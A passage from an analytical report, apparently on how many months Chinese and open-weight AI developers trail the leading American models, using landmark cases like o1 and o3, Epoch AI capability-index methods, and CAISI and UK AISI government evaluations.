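| o1 (142.7), 17 December 2024 | Any rival within one point | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.8), 24 February 2025 | 69 days |
| o1 | Any rival scores higher | Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6), 31 March 2025 | 104 days |
| o1 | Chinese model within one point | DeepSeek-R1, May version (142.0), 28 May 2025 | 162 days |
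| o1 | Chinese model scores higher | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (144.8), 25 July 2025 | 220 days |

The January version of R1 came out 34 days after the full o1, but Epoch AI's scores do not support calling it a match. It scored three points lower, and the two models' 90% confidence intervals just fail to overlap. The May version is within a point of o1 and their intervals overlap almost completely, so the difference could easily be noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 104-day lag is slightly longer than the 98-day lead for o1 in Epoch AI's other analysis. Both counts start at o1's release on 17 December, but they differ because the 98 days end on 25 March 2025, when Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the 104 days end on 31 March.

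The sixth way to measure the lag is by competition mathematics, where the result is by far the most favorable to DeepSeek. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for the December version of o1, a difference of much less than one question. By this measure DeepSeek caught up in 34 days. R1 also scored slightly higher on MATH-500. But Guo and colleagues report that it scored lower than o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and on short factual questions (30.1% against 47.0%). They took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because they had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. The 2024 exam also took place before the base model's July 2024 data cut-off, and DeepSeek's filter for test questions could not catch paraphrases, so the training data may have included paraphrased exam questions.

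The 34-day count also starts after OpenAI already had its result. OpenAI published the full o1's 74% on AIME in September, three months before releasing the model. Counting from that publication adds 96 days to every lag measured from the full o1's release, so DeepSeek took 130 days to match o1 at mathematics and about eight and a half months to match it on the index.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Epoch AI classifies as a non-reasoning model, came within one point of o1-preview on the index on 11 December 2024, 90 days after o1-preview's release. Google had a reasoning model eight days later, but it didn't need one to match o1-preview's score. The dates of the first working reasoning models are therefore better evidence of how long rivals took to reproduce OpenAI's method than the lags in the table.

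### Ten months of silence

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, give o1 as one of the main examples of a company hiding an important capability. They put the delay at ten months, from November 2023, when reports of Q* appeared, to September 2024. If Q* was an early version of the same method, DeepSeek released its first reasoning model about 12 months after OpenAI's discovery and R1 about 14 months after it. The May version of R1, the first DeepSeek model to match the full o1 on the index, came about 18 months after the discovery.

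These figures combine how long OpenAI had the main idea with how long it had a model as good as o1. It may have had the idea for ten months, but it can't have had such a model for all of that time if Q* was solving only grade-school problems in November 2023. A secret project with only the idea would still have needed months to get the full benefit. OpenAI hasn't published a history confirming that Q* led to o1, though the timing and the focus on mathematics are consistent with that.

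The ten months are still useful evidence, because rivals knew something had happened. The name Q*, the grade-school mathematics and the excitement at OpenAI were in the news by the end of November 2023. No rival publicly showed a comparable model until OpenAI released its own, and then several did so within about three months. The rumour seems to have helped rivals much less than the working product and the two-chart explanation did.

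OpenAI ended the secrecy by choice, so nobody knows how long it would otherwise have lasted. The ten months are roughly the minimum time a public match would have taken, but a rival could have had a similar model in private. Buck and Anders also think that increased competition has led companies to release models sooner after training them, and that a company confident of a large lead could go back to holding models for longer. A state project with no customers would have less reason to release anything.

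### Did followers copy the idea or already have it?

DeepSeek's quick response has at least three possible explanations: it rediscovered the method independently, worked it out from OpenAI's announcement, or already had most of the work under way. Staying silent would have given OpenAI much more time only if rivals needed the announcement.

DeepSeek already had some of what it needed to build a reasoning model when OpenAI released o1-preview. Its researchers had published GRPO seven months earlier, in February 2024, and used it to improve a mathematics model. DeepSeek also had strong base models and problems with checkable answers. The 69 days between o1-preview and R1-Lite seem short for building all of this from scratch.

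A team that already had the tools would have had enough time to build R1-Lite after OpenAI's announcement in September. R1-Zero's main training run took just over eight days, after tests on a smaller model, and R1-Lite was smaller than R1. R1-Lite also used a different base model, according to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. DeepSeek could have read the announcement, tried long chains of thought with GRPO, seen the accuracy rise and had R1-Lite ready by November, so the speed of its response doesn't show that it had started before the announcement.

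Weak evidence also suggests that other companies did not have the method. Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about reinforcement learning on chains of thought. This is hearsay, and it may apply to only some of those competitors. But it fits the fact that no competitor had released a rival model before September 2024, not even Google, which had ample compute and a long history in reinforcement learning.

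Most plausibly, several developers had the necessary tools, and OpenAI showed them which combination was worth scaling up. Rivals learned from the announcement that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought worked and kept improving with more compute, and they learned roughly what the resulting reasoning looked like. They could then stop spreading their effort over many possible approaches. Synthesis AI likewise treats R1 as a replication of o1 that confirmed many of the ideas behind reasoning models and then published them.

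Rivals may also have caught up at about the same time because their base models had all improved. Guo and colleagues believe that reinforcement learning brought out abilities already latent in the pre-trained model. If so, the method might not have worked well for most rivals in 2023, and some of OpenAI's ten months would reflect its stronger base models. Secrecy alone would then be less likely to preserve a project's lead, because rivals' base models would keep improving anyway.

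Rivals could also match o1 by copying OpenAI's outputs, and DeepSeek was accused of this after it released R1. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, which would have made copying harder. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of pre-training.

Some details were apparently easy to miss even after the general idea was public. In R1's first reinforcement-learning stage, DeepSeek set the clipping limit ε to 10, far looser than the 0.2 in the example above. Guo and colleagues call the setting crucial, because too low a value makes the model worse and too high a value can make training unstable. A rival could not have learned this from OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI presumably had similar tricks, and we can't tell from R1's results whether DeepSeek found the same ones.

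R1's release then removed most of the remaining secrecy. By early February 2025, within three weeks of the release, several groups were trying to reproduce R1 (Fortune, 2025). One was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, where the researcher Lewis Tunstall hoped that they could together "decipher the secrets of R1". DeepSeek had published the weights and the method but not its training data or code. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes a researcher who called R1 "quite influential" and said it had affected much of the reinforcement-learning work on language models in 2025. By then OpenAI could not have regained exclusive use of the basic method.

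R1's release did not mean DeepSeek had overtaken OpenAI, which had announced o1's successor, o3, a month earlier, on 20 December 2024. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* rejected the conclusion that China had caught up, but noted that R1 reportedly came from a team of only 100 to 150 engineers.

### The lag for o3

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, when R1's recipe had been public for almost three months. The same version of the index gives o3 a score of 147.1 and, from o3's release, these lags.

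| Rule | First match | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Any rival within one point | Grok 4 (xAI, 146.9), 9 July 2025 | 84 days |
| Any rival scores higher | Gemini 3 Pro (Google, 153.1), 18 November 2025 | 216 days |
| Chinese model within one point | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot, 146.1), 6 November 2025 | 204 days |
| Chinese model scores higher | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, 148.2), 27 January 2026 | 286 days |

Counting from the December announcement would add 117 days to each. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were closed, so outsiders could use them only through xAI's and Google's services. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking with some restrictions on use, so it counts as both an open-weight match and a Chinese one.

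Several of these results depend on tiny differences in score, and an earlier version of the index reverses some of them even though the models were the same. In that version, Epoch AI gave Grok 4 a score of 147.4 and o3 146.8, so a rival had passed o3 after 84 days instead of 216. The June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of o3 after 50 days, but Kimi K2 Thinking was 1.7 points behind and did not count as a match. The only safe conclusion is that the closest American rivals reached roughly o3's level in two to three months, and the closest Chinese developers probably needed seven months or more.

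DeepSeek took 130 days to pass o1-mini with a new method, but Chinese developers took longer to match o3, even though they used a method that was already public. This is partly because o1-mini was an easier target. Against the full o1, DeepSeek took 162 days by the looser rule, which is not so different from Moonshot's 204. OpenAI may also have had improvements in o3 that nobody else knew about, or may have used much more compute for reinforcement learning.

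Compute does not neatly explain the order in which rivals caught up either. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, while Moonshot reached nearly the same score with about 4.2 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth as much. Ordinary progress over the four months between the two models would explain only a small part of that difference. The Grok figure is speculative, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently, but Moonshot did not need to match the largest training runs to reach o3's level.

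### Gold medals at the 2025 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, allows a different kind of comparison because every contestant gets new problems at the same time. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of that year's six problems, earning 35 of 42 points, a gold-medal score. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think system. Former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, while the olympiad's coordinators graded Google's.

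Both companies had built their systems before the contest, so the two-day gap between their announcements doesn't measure how long it took Google to replicate OpenAI's result. They had either developed similar abilities in parallel or learned enough from earlier public work and each other's releases to reach the result at about the same time. Either way, OpenAI had no meaningful lead over Google on this kind of problem by July 2025, ten months after it introduced o1.

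Neither company released its gold-medal system to the general public at the time or published a full training recipe. DeepSeek produced the first open match in late November 2025, when it released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2 and a paper on how it had trained the model. DeepSeek reported that the model had also solved five of the six problems. The lag was a little over four months, almost the same as between o1-preview and R1. DeepSeek's result is weaker evidence of a match than Google's, because the problems and their solutions had been online since July.

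## Lags read from capability indexes

The landmark cases give only a handful of lags, but a capability index lets researchers calculate one for every day since 2023. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best Chinese model was on average about seven months behind the best American one between 2023 and late 2025, and about six months behind on 1 September 2026. These figures are sensitive to method. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, gives lags ranging from about six weeks to six months for a single model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, depending on the index and the way of measuring.

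### One scale for different tests

Few models take all the same tests. Developers lose interest in a benchmark once every new model scores near 100%, and older models would score close to zero on the benchmarks that replace it. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the ECI borrows a solution from educational testing called item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

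score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope, α, is how sharply scores rise with capability.

Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and another 150, both with a slope of 0.1. A model that gets 73% on the first has a capability of about 140, because 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73. A model that gets 50% on the second has a capability of 150, so it is 10 points ahead, even though no one has run both models on the same benchmark. The comparison works only because other models have scores on both benchmarks, which puts the two difficulties on the same scale. In practice, Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once.

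Epoch AI set the index's scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so the zero point is arbitrary and only differences between models' scores are meaningful. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and Epoch AI puts the rate for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year.

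Because the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines different skills into a single number, a rival could match a leader's score and still be well behind in the one skill that a government cares about. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits capability into four skills, partly because some benchmarks that people find trivial are hard for AI models.

### Calculating the lag for a given day

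To measure the gap between the United States and China, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on a given day and finds the last day on which the best American score was no higher. The lag is the time since then. The one-point tolerance from the GPT-4 comparison applies, so the rule is

L(t) = t − (the last day s on which U(s) ≤ R(t) + 1)

where U(s) is the best American score on day s and R(t) is the best Chinese score on day t. Four models from the September 2026 version of the index are enough to show how it behaves.

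| Model | Developer | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | 19 May 2026 | 153.55 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 July 2026 | 157.33 |

When Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max, the best Chinese score plus one point was 154.55. The best American score was last below that level on 10 December, when it was 153.06. GPT-5.2 Pro passed the level the next day. Counting from 10 December, the lag was 160 days.

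No better Chinese model came out for the next eight weeks, so the lag grew by a day every day and reached 217 days on 15 July. Kimi K3 then raised the threshold to 158.33. The American frontier had passed that level on 5 March with GPT-5.4 Pro, so the lag dropped overnight to 134 days. By 1 September, when Epoch AI took the data, it had risen to 181 days.

A plot of the lag therefore has a sawtooth shape. Chinese developers did not make 83 days' worth of progress on 16 July; they had also been making progress during the previous eight weeks. A lag measured on the day of a big Chinese release is a low point on the plot.

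### The published averages

Epoch AI has published three averages, using somewhat different rules.

| Comparison | Period | Average lag | Average gap | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China behind the US | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Not given | Score within one point |
| Open-weight behind closed | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) | 7 points | No statistically significant difference |
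| Open-weight behind closed | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 4 months | 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11) | Higher score in at least 5% of resampled data |

The maximum lag, 14 months, is how long it took a Chinese model to match GPT-4. Epoch AI rounds the 3.5-month figure in its October 2025 analysis to three months.

The first lag is twice the second over almost the same period, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. This is partly because some of the best open-weight models in 2024 were American. Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini, so open-weight models had no lag for a few weeks. The looser definition of a match also contributes to the difference.

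Epoch AI describes the 2026 gap between open and closed models as slightly larger than the earlier one, at 4 months rather than 3.5. This is not good evidence that the gap widened, because 4 months is well inside the first estimate's interval. The earlier estimate also averages over score levels, using for each level the time between a closed model reaching it (125, for example) and an open-weight model doing so, whereas the later one averages over days.

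### Why an 8-point gap became a 4-month lag

Epoch AI reports a lag of four months, but if the frontier rises by 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points should take about 6.9 months (8/14 of a year) to cross.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI defines a match. Epoch AI resamples the benchmark results and refits the index each time to estimate how much the scores could have varied by chance. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of these resamples, so a model that is probably worse can still count as a match. Epoch AI says the average lag would be six months if the open-weight model had to have the higher score. Four months is therefore close to the shortest lag consistent with the data, and six is the better central estimate.

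This kind of leniency has a large effect because the frontier rises in steps. For example, a hypothetical leader that releases a model every three months, each 3.5 points better than the last, gains 14 points a year.

| Date | Leader's score |
|---|---|
| 1 January | 150.0 |
| 1 April | 153.5 |
| 1 July | 157.0 |
| 1 October | 160.5 |

On 1 October its rival has a model that scores 152.5, 8 points behind. Under the strict rule, the lag is six months, because the leader was last at or below that level on 31 March. If the one-point shortfall against the April model is too small to be statistically significant, the rival counts as having matched that model, which was the leader's best until 30 June, and the lag falls to three months. On a smooth trend, ignoring a one-point gap would have shortened the lag by 26 days. Here it shortens the lag by 91 days, the whole time that the April model was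 in first place.

The steps can also lengthen a lag. On 31 December, the day before the leader's next release, the rival is still 8 points behind, but the strict lag has grown to nine months. Similarly, on 1 September 2026, Kimi K3 was 5.15 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or 4.4 months at 14 points a year, but the lag under Epoch AI's rule for the US and China was six months. No American model in the data had beaten Fable 5 since June, so the lag in days kept growing after the gap in points had stopped.

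Over many releases, these timing effects should roughly cancel out. But the 2026 analysis covers only five months, in which a handful of open-weight models held first place, so timing could easily explain the remaining gap between 6 and 6.9 months.

### Looking back from the follower and forward from the leader

The lags above are backward-looking. They measure how long ago the leader first reached the follower's current level. scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. A state project that had just made an advance would want to know the forward-looking gap. Nobody can observe it in advance, but it can be measured for older leading models that followers have already matched. The table applies the one-point rule to every model that has set an American record since GPT-5, again with the September scores.

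| American leader | Release | First Chinese match | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Qwen 3.6 Plus, 31 March 2026 | 236 days |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | Qwen 3.6 Plus, 31 March 2026 | 175 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, 19 May 2026 | 182 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 217 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 161 days |
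| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None by 1 September | At least 180 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | None by 1 September | At least 131 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | None by 1 September | At least 84 days |

The five completed waits average 194 days, a little over six months. That average is biased downward because it excludes the recent leaders that have gone longest without being matched. Small score differences can also change the measured waits. Kimi K3 fell 0.22 points short of counting as a match for GPT-5.4 Pro, and under a slightly looser rule that wait would have been 133 days.

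For leading models that nobody has matched, analysts have to extrapolate the lag. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has no official ECI score. scaling01 put it at about 161 and projected that the Chinese trend would reach that level on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. Projecting Moonshot and Z.ai separately gave just under nine months for each. These dates are probably a little late, because scaling01 used a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, and Epoch AI later put it nearly two points higher. The forward gap of nine to eleven months is still much longer than the backward gap of four to five months for Kimi K3, because American models improve faster than Chinese ones in scaling01's trend lines, and Mythos Preview was well above even the American line when it appeared.

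### A different index

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, publishes an Intelligence Index with weights that its staff choose. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a snapshot of the index from 17 June 2026 to calculate how many months each record-setting open-weight model was behind the first closed model with the same score. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It had since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months, and the latest record holder, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4.

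The lag appears to have narrowed dramatically, but much of the narrowing depends on the peak, which is doubtful. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V3 was only 106 days behind, or three and a half months. The version of the Artificial Analysis index that yaroslavvb used relies on benchmarks that were hard in 2026, and yaroslavvb warns that the ordering of 2023 models is noisy because older models score low on them. The series also has points only for days when a new open-weight model set a record, so it shows the lag only at its low points.

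The two indexes also give different lags for recent models. scaling01 compared Kimi K3 with the American models just above and just below it and found a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. Fitting trend lines instead gave 2.9 and 6.1 months. scaling01 prefers the ECI because the Artificial Analysis index puts 58% of its weight on agent tasks and short coding problems and ignores how difficult each benchmark is. But an index weighted towards paid work is a reasonable guide to commercial competition, and scaling01 accepts that the Artificial Analysis rankings agree well with users' experience. Both lags may be real, with Chinese developers six weeks behind at everyday coding and five months behind more generally.

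### Models missing from the index and scores that change

Epoch AI can score only models with enough public benchmark results, and it acknowledges that the leading closed developers do not always release their best models. Omitting an unreleased model may have little effect on the backward-looking lag. Mythos Preview was far above Kimi K3, so adding it at its April announcement date changes the gap in points but not the age of the level Kimi K3 had reached. Adding it on 24 February, when Anthropic's staff first had an early version, would lengthen Kimi K3's lag from 134 days to 143, assuming the early version was already as good.

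The correction is larger when a developer delays releasing the model that first reached a given level. OpenAI had GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it, which would have added seven months to the lag. Chinese developers also have unreleased models, which reduces the correction, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing and that this could add about a month to the true gap.

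Anthropic's internal scores can't fill this gap. In notes on *Epoch AI*, hugobowne explains that the company's version of the index adds many of its own benchmarks, which have few links to the public data, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The score of 181.8 for Anthropic's unreleased September model therefore can't be placed on the public curve.

Data for the early years are sparse. The standard ECI series begins in January 2023, and Epoch AI leaves out the first model from each country because neither was likely to be at the true frontier. GPT-4's score has a 90% interval about nine points wide, compared with five for Kimi K3. The longest lags in the US-China series come from this period, so the seven-month average depends heavily on the least reliable data.

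Scores already published can change when Epoch AI adds benchmarks and refits the index. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.35 in the data for the 2026 comparison of open and closed models and 161.71 in September, while GPT-5 stayed fixed at 150, so the measured gap between the two models grew by a quarter. A lag in days is less affected than a gap in points because it depends only on how the models rank. But it can still jump by weeks when two models with nearly equal scores change places.

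### Is the gap narrowing?

On the ECI, the lag shows no clear trend up to September 2026. Chinese developers took about five months to match o1, nearly seven to match o3, nearly eight to match GPT-5 and between five and seven to match the next few leading models. By Epoch AI's rule, the lag was 206 days on 1 January 2026 and 181 on 1 September, a difference much smaller than a single rise and fall of the lag as new models come out. The gap in points shrank from 8.6 to 5.2 over the same months, but it was still 8.9 on 15 July, the day before Moonshot released Kimi K3. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, released on 2 August with a score of 156.42, would have cut the gap to 6.1 even without Kimi K3.

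Other reports from 2026 seem to contradict each other. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed American ones in performance by 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Two months later, Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had widened from 4 points in January to 18, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, at 47.

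None of these figures is a lag in time, and the same models can produce either result depending on which benchmarks are chosen. For example, with a slope of 0.1, the equation at the start of this section gives models with capabilities of 150 and 158 scores of 88% and 94% on a benchmark of difficulty 130, a gap of 6 points. On a benchmark of difficulty 155, they score 38% and 57%, a gap of nearly 20 points. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that each benchmark is the product of a particular era and that applying one fixed set to all models is a mistake.

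Artificial Analysis had also changed its index between January and December. The new version gives 60% of the weight to questions that are not public and 55% to complex agent tasks, so the 4-point and 18-point gaps are not on the same scale. Huxiu's more useful comparison covers just over a month in the autumn, when the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, widening the gap from 12 points to 18. That is a real increase, so scaling01's July projection that Chinese models would overtake American ones on this index in late 2027 looks doubtful.

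It is too early to say whether the lag in months has widened as well. New American releases widen the gap in points immediately, but the backward-looking lag grows only as time passes without a stronger Chinese model. The only autumn estimate in months, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only cyber skills and puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. If Chinese developers take as long to match Fable 5.2, released in November, as they took to match the leading models since GPT-5, they will do so around May or June 2027.

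## Lags found by government and held-out tests

Many of the benchmarks used to estimate the lags above are public, so developers can train towards them. Governments now run their own tests, partly on questions that developers have not seen, and these tests usually show Chinese models further behind. In May 2026, the US government estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months.

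### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. It ran V4, an open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held-out tests. One was PortBench, built by CAISI, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language. The other was the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen. To place V4 on a trend, CAISI combined results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

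Like Epoch AI, CAISI uses item response theory, but in a simpler form that treats each task as a separate exam question:

p = σ(θ − δ)

This is Epoch AI's equation with the slope fixed at 1. Here θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, p is the chance of success, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are therefore e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their capabilities.

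CAISI reports capability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, a difference of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task should be higher by a factor of

3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5.

If V4 has a 10% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 58% chance. If V4 has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 should have 93%, and if V4 has 90%, GPT-5.5 should have 99%.

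V4's score was similar to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. Sampling error could change that lag by only about two weeks, because the 95% interval for V4 is ±28 points and the American frontier rose by roughly 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The choice of benchmarks affects the measured lag far more.

### Two months or eight

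DeepSeek's technical report put V4 roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both then about two months old. CAISI's results for V4 and Opus 4.6 show where the disagreement comes from.

| Benchmark | Questions | V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Public | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
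| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software) | Held out | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Held out | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4 averaged 88% on the first six benchmarks, compared with 87% for Opus 4.6, but it averaged 41% on the last three, compared with 56% for Opus 4.6. The first six results alone would support DeepSeek's claim that the two models were about equal.

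One possible cause is that DeepSeek trained V4 towards public tests, either by letting their questions into the training data or by practising on very similar problems. V4's weakness on both held-out tests fits this explanation. But V4 did just as badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges that CAISI later listed as public, so the secrecy of the questions probably doesn't fully explain the gap. The last three benchmarks were also the hardest for V4, which left more room for a gap than on the mathematics tests, where all three models scored above 90%.

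Chinese models also seem to do worse when they have to act over many steps than when they have to answer a question, whether or not the test is public. In an earlier CAISI test, in November 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking almost matched GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge (89.3% against 89.8%), and scored slightly higher on SMT 2025. On Cybench, another set of hacking challenges, it scored 40.0% against GPT-5's 73.5%.

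DeepSeek also chose which benchmarks to report, and any developer has a reason to pick ones that suit its model. It could get the two-month figure without misreporting anything. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, and DeepSeek's report did not include the three tests with the large gaps.

Test settings probably account for less of the difference. CAISI limited how much text a model could read and write on each task, and its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers' for reasons like this. But it applied the same limits to American models, so they would explain the lag only if they hurt V4 more. Prompts can also affect scores. When CAISI later tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, omitting a prompt Z.ai supplied lowered the mathematics scores by 5–10%.

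GLM-5.2 also did worse in government testing than public claims suggested. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described it in June as matching the agentic abilities of models such as Opus 4.8, and Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 44% for V4. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which implies a lag of about six months.

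### Is CAISI a fair judge?

CAISI has an interest in the answer, so it could favour tests on which American models do well. Its task under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan includes comparing American and "adversary" AI, and its parent agency says it exists partly to advance American leadership. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

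CAISI replies in the V4 evaluation that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them based on the results. This rules out dropping a test because V4 did well on it, but the set could still have favoured American models from the start, since CAISI had tested earlier Chinese models and knew roughly where they were weak.

The weighting also makes a large difference. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. Cyber and abstract reasoning each had only one of V4's nine benchmarks, so CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 would each get a fifth of the total weight, and PortBench a tenth. V4 did worst on these three tests, which would together count for half of the total. Someone who cared mainly about science and mathematics could reasonably give them much less weight and get a shorter lag.

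CAISI also changed its set of benchmarks between evaluations. The 15 it used for the GLM-5.2 trend left out ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, a cyber test. The fall in the lag from eight months for V4 to six for GLM-5.2 may partly reflect this change, so it is weak evidence that China was catching up.

Even the held-out tests may favor the American models. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but sent questions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. A test is no longer fully private once someone has used it on a closed model, and if OpenAI and Anthropic could see and keep the questions, they might learn something about the test that DeepSeek could not. There is no evidence that this happened.

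The best check on CAISI comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on its main set of cyber tasks. CAISI also chose Opus 4.6 as GLM-5.2's closest match on cyber. The two institutes cooperate, so they are not fully independent, but CAISI does not appear to have exaggerated the lag in cyber, the one area where another government can check it.

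### Public and private benchmarks compared

A wider set of 17 benchmarks shows a difference similar to the one in V4's scores. By about May 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly eight to ten months behind closed ones on the eight private benchmarks, and four to six months behind on the nine public ones.

Each of these lags is the time between the first closed model passing a score threshold, such as 40%, and the first open-weight model passing it. The thresholds are usually five percentage points apart. Wherever o1-preview was the first closed model to pass a threshold and DeepSeek-R1 was the first open-weight model to pass it, the lag is 4.3 months. The full set has about 110 lags.

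Two biases can inflate the private lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. CAISI avoided this by hosting V4 itself, and still found an eight-month lag. Some "private" tests are also less private for closed developers. OpenAI, for example, has had access to part of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, which could have helped its models pass thresholds early.

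Even so, the private figure is probably the better guide to general ability, because developers train models on the kinds of problem that appear in benchmarks and can do this most precisely when they have the questions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives another example, a test of whether models could reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Few developers are likely to have trained for this, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. That is longer than the average lag of four months on Epoch AI's general index for the first five months of 2026.

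For a state project, this means that lags read from public scores may be too short by several months.

### The lag in cyber skills

Governments have tested cyber skills more closely than most other abilities, because a model that can break into computers is an immediate security problem. The main estimates of the cyber lag from 2026 fall between four and seven months.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed models | Lag |
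|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | AISI, internal evaluations | Not given | 6–10 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
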